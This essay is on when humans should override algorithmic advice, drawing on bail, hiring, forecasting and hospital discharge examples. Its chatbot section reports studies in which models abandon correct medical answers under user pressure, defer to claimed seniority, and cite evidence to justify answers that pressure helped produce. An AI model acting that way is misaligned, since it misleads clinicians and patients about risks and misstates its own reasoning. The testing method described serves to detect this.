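In the main analysis, Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, at the judges' existing release rates. The researchers estimate that following the algorithm at those rates would have prevented about 300 offences a year.

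They also compared the judges with a rule that released the same number of people at random, and 69% of the judges had a higher misconduct rate than the random rule. This estimate is much less certain than the 90% figure. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance might have shifted an estimate, is 14.1 points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 40% to nearly all of the judges.

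Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if every defendant had been released. If both figures are exact, the people the judges detained were safer, on average, than those they released. The estimate has a standard error of 1.0, so the gap could be due to chance, but there is little sign that the judges were detaining the riskier defendants.

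In the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, Angelova and colleagues again find that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm and 10% do better, and they describe most judges' overrides as no better than random. The averages of 2.4 points and 69% are from the 2023 version.

The results changed little when the researchers counted only violent offences, or when they instead weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. With the weights, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. This suggests that a different aim, such as preventing violence rather than missed court dates, doesn't explain the judges' worse results. The weaker judges also weren't trading accuracy for racial fairness, since judges who beat the algorithm on one tended to beat it on the other.

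The recommendation should therefore be the default for most judges using this algorithm in this court, but not necessarily in other courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) on the Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial tool. On its own, the tool misclassified more defendants than the judges did and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail. In a randomised trial, judges who had the tool followed its recommendations 70% of the time and had about the same error rates as judges without it.

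### What separated the better judges

The better judges were hard to recognise. They had no more years of experience than the others and overrode the algorithm about as often. Politics, gender, race and a law degree didn't distinguish them either. Only a background in law enforcement did, and judges who had one were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. That estimate is rough, and the researchers tested enough characteristics that one might have stood out by chance.

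"Better" is also a loose label, because the estimates for individual judges were too noisy for a firm ranking. Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the high-skill group if the probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some judges in that group may well have done worse. On average, the high-skill group still lowered misconduct by 1.5 points compared with the algorithm, while the other judges raised it by 3.5 points.

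High-skill and low-skill judges used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way. Both groups were about 2 percentage points more likely to release someone on a drug charge than the risk score alone would suggest, and 13 to 15 points less likely to release someone on probation or parole. The researchers built a separate model of each group's habits, using only those facts. The two models did about equally well, and both were slightly worse than the original algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than their model. The low-skill judges did worse than theirs, so they would have improved by sticking to their own usual practice.

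The difference therefore seems to come from facts the algorithm did not use. Judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that included such facts, so the researchers could see much of what the judges saw. The low-skill judges were more reluctant than the others to release people with no telephone number or with an address in another state, although neither predicted risk particularly well. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult or with aggravating factors noted in the report, although these did predict misconduct.

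A missing telephone number is as tempting a reason to override as the news about the carer, because both are specific to the case and the algorithm hasn't counted either. Only checking them against outcomes can show which one matters.

The low-skill judges also reacted more to striking events. In the four shifts after they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 points, though such a case is very little evidence about the next person in court. The high-skill judges' rate barely changed. Across all the judges, the extra people detained were mainly defendants the algorithm rated as low risk, and the misconduct rate of those released didn't noticeably improve.

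A survey of 28 of the judges fits this account. High-skill judges were more likely to weigh mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting money bail, and less likely to weigh demographic facts, especially race. They also made more use of conditions such as drug treatment and supervision, so some of their success may come from making release safer, which is a different skill from forecasting. These findings are suggestive, because the researchers didn't assign judges to use particular kinds of information.

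### Hiring, sales and case assignment

Hiring managers face a similar choice. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw whether each applicant was in the highest, middle or lowest group but could still choose whom to hire (National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*). Employees hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers made an exception when they hired someone from a lower group even though a higher-scoring applicant was available.

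Hoffman and colleagues could not observe how long rejected applicants would have stayed. They instead compared managers who had similar applicants to choose from, much as the bail study compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner on average. Some of these managers may have been looking for qualities that length of service doesn't capture, such as friendliness to customers. But the managers' main duty was to fill vacancies, and employees who leave early create new ones.

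Sales forecasting is easier to study in one respect, because the firm usually finds out how much it sold whatever anyone predicted. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied supply-chain companies where software makes a first forecast and planners then adjust it, supposedly to allow for exceptional circumstances. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which the researchers attributed to optimism. In the 2006 version, Fildes and colleagues also found that planners used news that should raise demand much less effectively than news that should lower it.

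When software forecasts a quantity, the size of an override matters as well as its direction. If the software predicts sales of 1,000 and the true figure is 1,100, any adjusted forecast between 1,000 and 1,200 is an improvement. A planner who raises the forecast to 1,300 has moved it in the right direction but doubled the error. An adjustment helps only if it is in the right direction and less than twice the size of the software's error. A company should therefore record how far its planners moved each forecast, and it may want a different default for each direction. If its record resembles the one Fildes and colleagues found, planners should need a better reason to raise a forecast than to lower it.

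People sometimes make better decisions than software. In a randomised experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, Ferreira and Cermeño León gave some analysts lists of cases chosen by their managers and others lists generated by an algorithm (*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, 2026). The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. The researchers report that managers use their discretion for matching, which presumably means giving each case to an analyst who can handle it. Suggested completion dates, randomly assigned to individual cases, raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points. So the agency had good reason to let managers assign cases and software propose deadlines.

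The managers in Peru chose their own lists rather than correcting the algorithm's, so the experiment can't show whether overriding its lists would have helped. It does show that an organisation shouldn't assume the algorithm is the better starting point. A manager may know who has just come back from leave or who has handled a similar case, and such facts come up in nearly every assignment. A bail judge with five minutes and a written report has fewer chances to draw on such knowledge.

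### When the system improves

Older experiments found that people using an algorithm's advice often did worse than the algorithm alone. In 2021, Hemmer and colleagues found 53 articles that reported results for people alone, for the algorithm alone and for people using its advice. People using the advice did best in only 16 of them.

AI has changed a good deal since then, but the tools used in courts have changed much less. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that most are still simple statistical formulas. The only one they found in use that relied on advanced machine learning was at Pennsylvania's parole board. So even the recent court studies mostly compare people's performance with that of fairly simple systems.

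A more accurate system is harder to override well. Suppose a doctor corrects half of a system's errors but also overrides 10% of its correct answers. If the system is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, she will correct 100 errors and spoil 80 right answers, so her overrides help. If the hospital then buys a system that is right in 950 cases and her rates stay the same, she will correct 25 errors and spoil 95 right answers, so the hospital would do better if she stopped overriding.

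The bail study had a similar result. When Angelova and colleagues compared the judges with a more sophisticated algorithm they had built, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%. The judges had not seen this algorithm's recommendations, so the result only suggests what might happen in use. A hospital that replaces its system should start a new count and be especially wary of relying on an old record that favours the staff.

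A chatbot's supplier may change the underlying model several times a year, perhaps before the hospital has collected enough outcomes to judge the previous one. The figures from bail, hiring and sales can't replace those outcomes, because they concern systems that apply a fixed procedure to a fixed set of inputs. The hospital can keep some old cases with known outcomes and test each new version on them, but this doesn't test what staff do with the chatbot's advice.

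### Choosing the default

When the hospital has enough overrides with known outcomes in one kind of case, the person's judgement should stand in those cases if most of the overrides were right, and otherwise the system's should. But if an unnecessary night in hospital does much less harm than a relapse at home, keeping patients in against the system's advice may be worthwhile even when most of them would have been fine at home.

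The hospital will often have to estimate some outcomes, as the bail researchers did, because it can't see how the patients it kept in would have done if discharged. It can estimate them only if chance largely determines which doctor sees which patient, and if the doctors differ in how readily they discharge people. If one consultant always takes the hardest cases, her patients will do worse for reasons unrelated to her overrides.

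A new system may have no local record. The hospital can then keep the staff's judgement as the default while it records the system's forecasts and compares them with what happens, even if formulas have done well elsewhere.

Since some judges did better than the algorithm, the hospital might want to give each doctor her own default. Past performance predicts later performance to some extent. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves, after allowing for statistical noise. But even with about 600 cases per judge on average, they couldn't reliably estimate how good each judge was.

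When few doctors override well, a good run is weaker evidence of skill than it appears. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 doctors get 60% of their overrides right in the long run, and the other 900 get 40% right. About 18 of the better doctors and 32 of the weaker ones will get exactly 12 of their first 20 right. A doctor with that record therefore has only a 36% chance of being one of the better ones. If her total reaches 24 right out of 40, the chance rises to 74%. Until a doctor has a long record, the hospital should give her the same default as her colleagues.

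The senior doctor on the ward has no record of this kind. If past overrides by staff who had read the same chart were mostly wrong, the 5% should stand, however certain he is and however eloquent his colleague is. The nurse knows something the system hasn't used, so her override shouldn't be averaged with theirs. Suppose that in 20 of the hospital's last 100 overrides, someone knew a relevant fact that the system hadn't used, and 15 of those overrides were right. In the other 80, the person simply disagreed, and 25 were right. Only 40 of the 100 were right, so the system's recommendation should be the default. But overrides like the nurse's were right 75% of the time, and the rest only 31%. If the hospital never recorded why people overrode the system, it will know only the 40% figure and may tell her to send the patient home.

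## Finding out what you know that the system did not use

If overrides backed by a new fact turn out right much more often than the rest, everyone on the ward has a reason to say that theirs is one of them. Most people will say it sincerely. The senior doctor might point out that the patient missed two outpatient appointments last year, which is true and plainly relevant. So is the nurse's news that the carer has left. Four questions, asked in order, can tell these two claims apart:

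1. What is the fact?
2. Could the system have seen it, directly or through something that stands in for it?
3. Does it predict the outcome?
4. Would you have noticed it if it had pointed the other way?

### Is it a fact, and has the system used it?

A fact here is something another person could check without knowing what the speaker wants to do about it. "His carer moved out on Tuesday" is a fact because somebody can ring the carer, whereas "He isn't ready to go home" is the conclusion being argued for. If the senior doctor's colleague listed the facts in his speech, they would all be in the chart already. A hunch that nobody can put into words also fails this test, though it may still deserve consideration if similar hunches usually prove right.

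Stating the fact also helps you see what you don't know about it. If the nurse knows only that the patient said his carer "has gone", she should find out whether the carer has gone for good before she thinks about percentages.

If the model's inputs include missed appointments, then 5% is already the relapse rate for patients who miss them, and a doctor who raises the figure because of them is counting them twice. This mistake is easy to make because a detail the doctor has just found on page 40 of the notes feels new.

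The list has no entry for carers, but other entries may already give the model part of the nurse's news, such as the number of home-care visits or whether the patient lives alone. The *overlap* is the share of one source's information that another already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the value of an AI system's advice depends partly on what it adds to what the person already knows. Likewise, the nurse's news is useful only for what it adds to the 5%.

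A fact can predict relapse quite well and still add nothing to the model's estimate. Suppose the model rates half of 1,000 patients as severe cases, with a 15% risk, and half as mild cases, with a 5% risk. Five hundred patients came by ambulance, 400 of them severe, and the other 500 came on foot, 100 of them severe. If the model's figures are right for both kinds of arrival, 13% of the ambulance patients will relapse and 7% of the others. A doctor who has noticed this pattern over the years is right about it. But among the patients the model puts at 5%, those who came by ambulance are no more likely to relapse than those who came on foot, because ambulance patients relapse more often overall only because more of them are severe cases.

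So the useful comparison is between patients with the same score. The hospital's 14% figure for patients without a carer comes from such a comparison, because everyone in those records had the same inputs as this patient. The model had already used any of those inputs that partly indicate whether a patient has a carer.

The nurse can't answer any of this unless she knows what the model uses. A hospital should therefore show the list of inputs beside the score, along with the values the model had for this patient. With only the list, she might think the model had information about the carer when somebody had left that box blank.

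### Does it predict the outcome, and how did it come up?

Many facts that a system hasn't used predict little or nothing, like the missing telephone numbers that put off the weaker bail judges. On the ward, an example might be that the patient was rude to the night staff. That should change the 5% estimate only if rude patients relapse more often than polite ones with the same score, even though it is new, easy to check and may make everyone feel that he isn't himself.

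The carer may have been the one who made sure he took his tablets, so her departure could plausibly lead to relapse. The figures from past patients are better evidence of that link, because plausible explanations are easy to invent. The figures also show which outcome the loss of a carer predicts. It might make a patient more likely to return to hospital because he can't cook for himself, which wouldn't be a reason to raise a forecast of relapse. How far to move the forecast is a separate calculation.

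In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with professional radiologists. The radiologists performed better when they had contextual information the AI system lacked, but the system's predictions did not improve their performance on average.

The last of the four questions is how the fact reached the ward. Suppose the senior doctor saw the 5%, thought it absurd and went back through the notes until he found the missed appointments. If the screen had shown 20%, he would have had no reason to look. If the patient had kept every appointment, he wouldn't have mentioned the appointments. A doctor who looks only for reasons to keep a patient will find them for nearly everyone.

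The nurse should ask herself the same question. If she asks every patient about arrangements at home before discharge, she would have heard about a devoted carer as readily as a missing one. If she hears about carers only when one walks out, her news about this patient is still true and 14% is still the right figure for him, but the forecasts for patients who have a carer will be too high. Staff who hear only bad news will raise the forecast for the 100 patients without a carer to 14% and leave the other 900 at 5%, although the true rate for those 900 is 4%. They will expect 59 relapses where there are 50. One remedy is to ask about carers routinely and lower the forecast when the answer is reassuring.

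Searching selectively can also mislead her about this one patient, because she may stop looking as soon as she finds a reason to override. Before she overrides, she should look for evidence against that reason, such as a sister who has agreed to move in with the patient.

### Mixing two forecasts in the same proportion every time

People who have private information often use it badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) studied how people revise an algorithm's forecasts. They divide the features of a case into public ones, which the algorithm uses, and private ones, which only the person can see. They suspected that people take a weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, using the same weights in every case, whether or not they have useful private information. This is *constant weighting*, which they call naïve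 advice weighting.

In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give the algorithm's prediction the same weight each time, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. They stuck too closely to the algorithm when they had valuable information it lacked, and strayed too far from it when they had none.

A little algebra shows why one habit produces both mistakes. Call the software's forecast *S*, and suppose for now that it reads the public information correctly. A planner working alone would misread that information by some amount *m*, and would add *d* for the effect of what only she knows. Her own forecast is therefore *S* + *m* + *d*, and the best forecast is *S* + *d*. If she gives her own forecast a weight of *w* and the software's the rest, she ends up with

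*S* + *w*(*m* + *d*).

She should have dropped her misreading and kept all of her private information, but the result includes part of each.

Suppose the software correctly predicts sales of 1,000 in an ordinary week, and the planner's own forecasts run 100 too high. Her forecast is 1,100, so she splits the difference and settles on 1,050, which is 50 worse than leaving the software alone. The next week, a promotion that the software doesn't know about will add 400 sales. The software still predicts 1,000 and her forecast is 1,500, so splitting the difference gives 1,250, when the right answer is 1,400. No constant weight would be right in both weeks, because her forecast should get no weight in the first and 80% in the second.

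In their second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told people which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This cut prediction error by 25%, which shows that people can benefit from knowing what information the system had even when they don't know how it works. In the third experiment, the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. This cut error by 34%.

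*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) had reached similar advice from the forecaster's side. It compared asking people for their own complete forecast with asking only for an adjustment based on their private information. The paper proved that the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people make random errors, and experiments with students and online workers supported this. The advantage grows as people handle the public information less consistently, because the adjustment leaves that information to the algorithm. It shrinks as they handle the private information less consistently, and it disappears if they are perfectly consistent, which ward staff are unlikely to be.

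These experiments were easier for people than work on a ward is, because the researchers supplied the private information and nobody had to work out whether they had any. The algebra also favors the software, because it assumes the software reads the public information correctly. If the software misreads it too, and its errors are unrelated to the planner's, there is some reason to give her reading some weight. That weight should depend on how accurate each has been in the past and apply only to the public part of the forecast, with the promotion still counted in full.

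### When the right answer lies outside the range

When one forecaster has private information, the truth often lies outside the range between the two forecasts, so splitting the difference is less safe than it seems. Suppose the planner's own forecasts run 100 too low instead of too high. In the week of the promotion, she would forecast 1,300 and the software would forecast 1,000. The right answer is still 1,400, which is higher than any average of the two.

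The best forecast is more extreme than either her own or the software's whenever her misreading pulls in the opposite direction from her private information. If she is equally likely to misread in either direction, this happens in about half the cases where she knows something useful.

Private information can go unnoticed when the two forecasts agree. Suppose the nurse is an optimist who would ordinarily forecast close to 0% for a patient like this one, and the news about the carer raises her forecast to 5%. The model's forecast is also 5%, so she signs the papers, but the right figure is 14%. The forecasts match only because her optimism offset the news. A ward will miss cases like this if it asks about private information only when somebody objects. It should ask everyone what they know that the system didn't use before asking whether they agree.

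### Giving the fact to a chatbot

If the system is a chatbot, the nurse can give it the missing fact instead of adjusting the estimate herself. But chatbots tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, which is called *sycophancy*. If she types that the patient obviously can't go home because his carer has left, and the estimate rises from 5% to 20%, she doesn't know how much of the rise is due to the carer leaving and how much is due to the chatbot agreeing with her.

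Older models were often sycophantic in medical tests. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that models went along with illogical requests for medical information even when they had the knowledge to reject them. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, a review, describes a test called EchoBench, in which a confident user asked models to confirm a wrong reading of a medical image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the commercial models, gave up a correct answer in 46% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 59%. Models gave up correct answers most often when users presented themselves as senior physicians.

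Newer models are still sycophantic. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, let models answer a multiple-choice question, then offered them another option that was always wrong. GPT-5.4 switched to that option on about 17% of diagnosis questions and 12% of treatment questions. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four more recent models and found large differences between them. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's endorsed answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. The tests differ too much to show how fast sycophancy is falling, but a nurse can't assume that her chatbot is free of it.

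### Three fresh sessions

She can test for it by giving the chatbot the same case in three new conversations, with any memory of earlier ones switched off. The conversations need to be new because the first one already contains her objection, and anything in a conversation can affect the next answer. Each time, she asks for the probability of relapse. The table shows what she might see if she ran each version five times.

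| What she adds to the case | Estimates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4–6% |
| "His only carer moved out on Tuesday." | 11–14% |
| "I disagree with people who call him low-risk." | 4–6% |

With these results, she can be fairly confident that the fact moved the estimate and that her opinion didn't. If the last row had instead read 10–13%, the chatbot would have been responding to pressure, since she had told it nothing about the patient. In that case, she should discard the 20% from her original conversation and use the estimate from the session in which she stated the fact without her opinion.

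Researchers use much the same contrast. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates messages that only express doubt from those that supply relevant information. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* compares models' diagnoses under neutral, misleading and authoritative prompts.

The wording matters in all three sessions. The fact should come without "obviously" and without the nurse's job title, because Guo and colleagues found that models generally switched more often when the suggestion seemed to come from an expert. The disagreement shouldn't include a figure. *Not One Belief* (2026) points out that earlier experiments usually combined an objection with an alternative answer, so they couldn't show which of the two had changed the model's answer. The two may also work differently inside the model, since *Tracing mechanisms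 of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that a bare "Are you sure?" acts through different components from a stated opinion. A chatbot that keeps its answer after one could therefore change it after the other, so a careful tester would try both.

She should ask for a probability because a recommendation can stay the same when the estimate behind it changes. The chatbot might still recommend discharge after its estimate rises from 5% to 9%. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about experiments that count changed answers. A model changes its answer only when the user's influence outweighs how firmly it held that answer, so two models can give a user's claim equal weight even if only one of them changes its answer.

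The runs are repeated because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 each question 50 times before challenging it, and its answers varied on nearly half of the business questions. If the estimates in the first row of the table had ranged from 3% to 15%, the difference between the first and second rows could have been ordinary variation between runs.

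Even a neutral statement can work as a hint. A person who mentions a carer presumably thinks the carer matters, and in Guo and colleagues' main test the user offered no opinion, only another option to consider. You can check for this in a fourth session by stating the opposite fact, "His carer is staying with him." If the estimate falls slightly, the chatbot is responding to the sentence's meaning. If it rises, any mention of a carer is enough to push it up.

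All this is a lot to ask of a nurse in the middle of a shift. A hospital could run the sessions beforehand on a few dozen old cases, repeat them whenever the supplier changes the model, and tell staff how easily the chatbot's answer changes when someone disagrees with it.

### What the sessions cannot show

If the nurse disagrees without giving a reason and the chatbot changes its estimate, the nurse can't tell why it changed. Guo and colleagues compared questions that a model had answered the same way every time with questions on which its answers had varied. On business questions, GPT-5.4 switched 14% of the time when its answers had been consistent and 30% when they had varied, so some of what looks like flattery may be uncertainty. On diagnosis, the subject closest to the ward's work, the difference was negligible (17% and 18%).

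Shapira and colleagues go further and doubt that models yield mainly to win the user's approval. When they told models that only an independent grader would see the answer, the user's false claim had about as much influence as before. Models also followed false claims from apparently reliable outside sources far more often than false claims from the user. On this account, a sycophantic model treats the user's opinion as evidence and gives it too much weight. That seems to fit the ward's case, where a nurse's disagreement is presumably some evidence, though much weaker than a fact. Whatever the explanation, if the estimate moves when she has supplied no fact, it isn't independent support for her view.

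A model can also hold firm under disagreement without having good judgement. Claude Opus 5 seldom gave in to users, but it resisted a credible source nearly as much, adopting the source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. On half of the questions in that comparison, the model's first answer was wrong and the source's was right. So if none of the nurse's sessions changes the 5%, the chatbot may have judged the carer irrelevant, or it may just tend not to change its answers.

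*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) considers reducing sycophancy by telling a model to change its answer only when re-examination or checkable grounds support the change. But when Shapira and colleagues told models not to defer to the user, the models also became less willing to accept answers from reliable sources. A hospital that adds such an instruction should repeat the session with the carer in it, to check that the chatbot still responds to facts.

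Asking the chatbot why it changed its estimate won't establish the real reason. *BeliefScope* (2026), which varies evidence and pressure separately, notes that a model can cite the evidence to justify an answer that something else helped to produce. The chatbot may well say it changed its estimate because the carer had left, when the change was mostly due to the nurse's tone.

The sessions also can't show that the new estimate is right. The studies of sycophancy mostly use exam questions with known answers, but nobody on the ward knows yet whether this patient will relapse. A chatbot would pass every test in the table if it went from 5% to 40% when told about the carer and didn't move when someone disagreed without giving a reason. Yet its estimate would be almost three times the relapse rate of the hospital's past patients without a carer.

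## Working out whether the new evidence is strong enough

The nurse knows a fact that predicts relapse and that the system did not use. She still has to decide whether it predicts relapse strongly enough to keep the patient in. That depends on how high his risk looked before she learned this fact, how much the fact changes that risk, and how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be.

### The override test

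Suppose a night in hospital that the patient didn't need costs 1 unit, and sending home a patient who then relapses costs 6. The units could be money or harm, because only their ratio matters. Right decisions cost nothing. If the risk of relapse is *p*, keeping the patient costs 1 − *p* on average and discharging him costs 6*p*, so keeping him is the cheaper choice when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > 1/6.

The left-hand side is the *odds* of relapse, the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Odds of 1/6 equal a probability of 1/7, or about 14.3%. This is the *action threshold*, the probability above which changing the decision has a lower expected harm than keeping it. The system's estimate of 5% is well below the threshold, so discharge is the right recommendation given the information the system had.

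The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that the patient will relapse. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. Someone should therefore override a recommendation to discharge when

likelihood ratio > threshold odds ÷ system's odds.

A risk of 5% is odds of 1/19, so the nurse needs a ratio above 19/6, or about 3.2. If the system recommends keeping a patient in, the nurse needs a ratio below the threshold to override it. At a risk of 30%, the ratio must be below 0.39 to send him home, which means the evidence must be at least 2.6 times as common among patients who stay well as among those who don't.

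The ratio, like the 14%, has to come from patients the system would score alike. Suppose the patient's sister mentions that he spent a month in another hospital last spring, and such a stay is six times as common among patients who relapse as among those who don't. If nothing in the system's data reflects the stay, his risk rises from 5% to 24%, and he should remain in hospital. But his record may already show the new prescriptions and missed appointments that came with the stay. Among patients with the same prescriptions and appointments, the stay might be only 1.5 times as common in those who relapse. His risk is then 7.3%, and he should go home.

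The nurse's evidence falls just short of the threshold. In the hospital's records of 1,000 patients with the same inputs, 14 of the 50 who relapsed had no carer at home (28%), compared with 86 of the 950 who didn't relapse (9%). The likelihood ratio is therefore 3.1, which gives the same 14% chance of relapse as before. If the hospital thought a missed relapse was seven times as bad as a needless night, the threshold would be 12.5%, and she should keep him in. The senior doctor has no evidence to put into this test unless his confidence or rank turns out to have a likelihood ratio of its own.

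### When the system's 5% is wrong

The test treats the 5% as accurate. If the system is badly calibrated at this hospital, the ratio a person needs can be very different. The table uses the same costs as before.

| Actual relapse rate among patients scored 5% | Ratio needed to override | Risk after a fact with a ratio of 6 | Risk after a fact with a ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 6.5 | 13% | 3.7% |
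| 5% | 3.2 | 24% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 1.5 | 40% | 14.3% |
| 20% | None | 60% | 27% |

If the system exaggerates the risk, even the strong fact isn't enough. If the true rate is 10%, the weak fact brings the patient exactly to the threshold, where neither choice is better. If it's 20%, the ward should keep him even without a new fact.

The hospital can correct this by grouping past patients by score and replacing each score with that group's relapse rate, based on the outcomes it knows. It should do so before anyone calculates a ratio. Otherwise, a nurse who senses that the scores run low may raise the risk estimate for every patient and believe that her facts justify the increase.

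### Weighing an opinion about a number

Likelihood ratios suit yes-or-no outcomes. When software forecasts a quantity, such as next week's sales, and a planner has a different figure in mind, the question is how far to move towards hers. Suppose that neither forecast runs high or low on average. Call the software's typical error *s* and the planner's *h* (strictly, these are standard deviations), and the correlation between their errors *r*. The weight on the planner's figure that makes the average squared error smallest is

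*w* = (*s*² − *r s h*) / (*s*² + *h*² − 2*r s h*),

and the software's figure gets the rest. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of research on mixing forecasts, traces this approach to work by Bates and Granger in 1969.

If the software typically misses by 100 units and the planner by 200, and their errors are unrelated, her figure should still get a weight of 20%. But if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the numerator of the formula is 100² − 0.5 × 100 × 200, which is zero, so her figure should get no weight. Errors like these would arise if her figure were the software's figure plus some unrelated errors of her own.

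If the correlation is higher still, the planner's weight becomes negative. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016), which deals with the same problem for measurements, puts the turning point where the correlation equals the smaller error divided by the larger. At a correlation of 0.8, her weight is about −33%. If the software forecasts 1,000 and she forecasts 1,300, the best forecast is 900. It falls below both figures because she makes larger versions of the software's mistakes, so her figure shows which way the software has gone wrong.

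Few organisations should act on a negative weight, though, because correlations are hard to measure. Using zero instead is usually safer. With 30 past forecasts, if the measured correlation is 0.5, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7, and the planner's best weight anywhere from about 15% to −20%. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) also warns that weights allowed to go below zero can be unstable.

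The zero weight applies to the planner's opinion, not to her private information. Giving her zero weight in the week of a promotion that is missing from the software's data would be constant weighting again. For the same reason, the ward can reasonably ignore the senior doctor's estimate and still act on information he mentions while defending it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues show how much depends on whether two sources are independent. In their example, one person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from either one has a likelihood ratio of 70, but the disease is so rare that the patient's risk is only 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are unrelated, the risk is 83.1%.

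Now suppose that the AI reads the doctor's notes and flags the same patients she does. Its flag adds no information, so the risk stays at 6.5%. Even when the AI's flags only partly overlap with hers, they can add little. If the AI flags 90% of the ill patients she has already flagged and 60% of the healthy ones she has flagged by mistake, its ratio given her flag is 1.5 instead of 70, and the risk rises only to 9.5%. A doctor who still believes the risk is 83.1% is showing *correlation neglect*, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence.

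Amin and colleagues work out what this mistake costs when the outcome is a number. They imagine a large pool of clues, with the person seeing some and the AI seeing others. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. They measure each source by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, τ_H that of the person's clues and τ_A that of the AI's, and *T* is the sum of all three, then a person who ignores the overlap has an average squared error of

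1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*².

The first term is the error she would have if the sources were independent. The other is the error added by overlap, which arises because the AI adds less information than she thinks and because she counts the shared clues twice. Suppose τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, so that her error without the AI is 0.5. An AI half as precise as she is would reduce her error to 0.4 if they shared no clues. If she already had two-thirds of the AI's clues, her error would be 0.507, slightly worse than without the AI.

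In general, the model has three patterns, depending on the overlap. The table gives an example of each, still with τ₀ and τ_H equal to 1. The last three columns show the AI's precision as a multiple of the person's.

| Share of the AI's clues that the person already has | Person alone does best | Person with AI does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | Up to 2.6 | Above 2.6 |
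| 67% | Up to 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.1 | Above 1.1 |
| 85% | Up to 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When the overlap is below a half, even a weak AI helps. Between a half and an upper limit (three-quarters in this example), a weak AI does harm but a somewhat better one helps. Above that limit, whichever of the person and the AI is more precise should decide alone. These results all arise because the person doesn't allow correctly for the overlap. Someone who did would never do worse for seeing the AI's answer.

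Better software doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap. Amin and colleagues show that if a new version draws more clues from the same kinds of record, the share that the person already has stays about the same. Access to a new kind of record would change that share. They therefore suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss. Their results are mathematical, and they did not measure overlap in real workplaces. They also assume that people know exactly how reliable each source is, which hospital staff probably don't.

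### What radiologists did with an AI's estimate

Agarwal and colleagues looked for this mistake in their experiment, which they updated in August 2026. They had 227 radiologists read old chest X-rays, with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without probabilities from an AI that was given only the image. Accuracy here means agreement with five experienced chest radiologists.

The clinical history brought the radiologists 4% closer to the experts' answers on average. The AI didn't help on average, even though it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and they moved their estimates towards its predictions. This is because gains in some cases were offset by losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain.

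To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner, who would multiply the odds from her own reading by the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction. In their model, a person who gives either number too little weight raises it to a power below 1. They estimated powers of 0.88 for the radiologists' own odds and 0.26 for the AI's ratio. A prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 10 therefore multiplied them by about 1.8.

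Giving the AI too little weight can't explain why its predictions did harm, because a radiologist who moves only part of the way in the right direction still becomes more accurate. The radiologists also seem to have treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, when both came from the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist estimates a 60% chance that this patient has it, and the AI estimates 30%. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she will raise her own, because 30% is above the 10% base rate. But she should lower it, because the AI would usually give a figure higher than 30% for an image that really warranted 60%.

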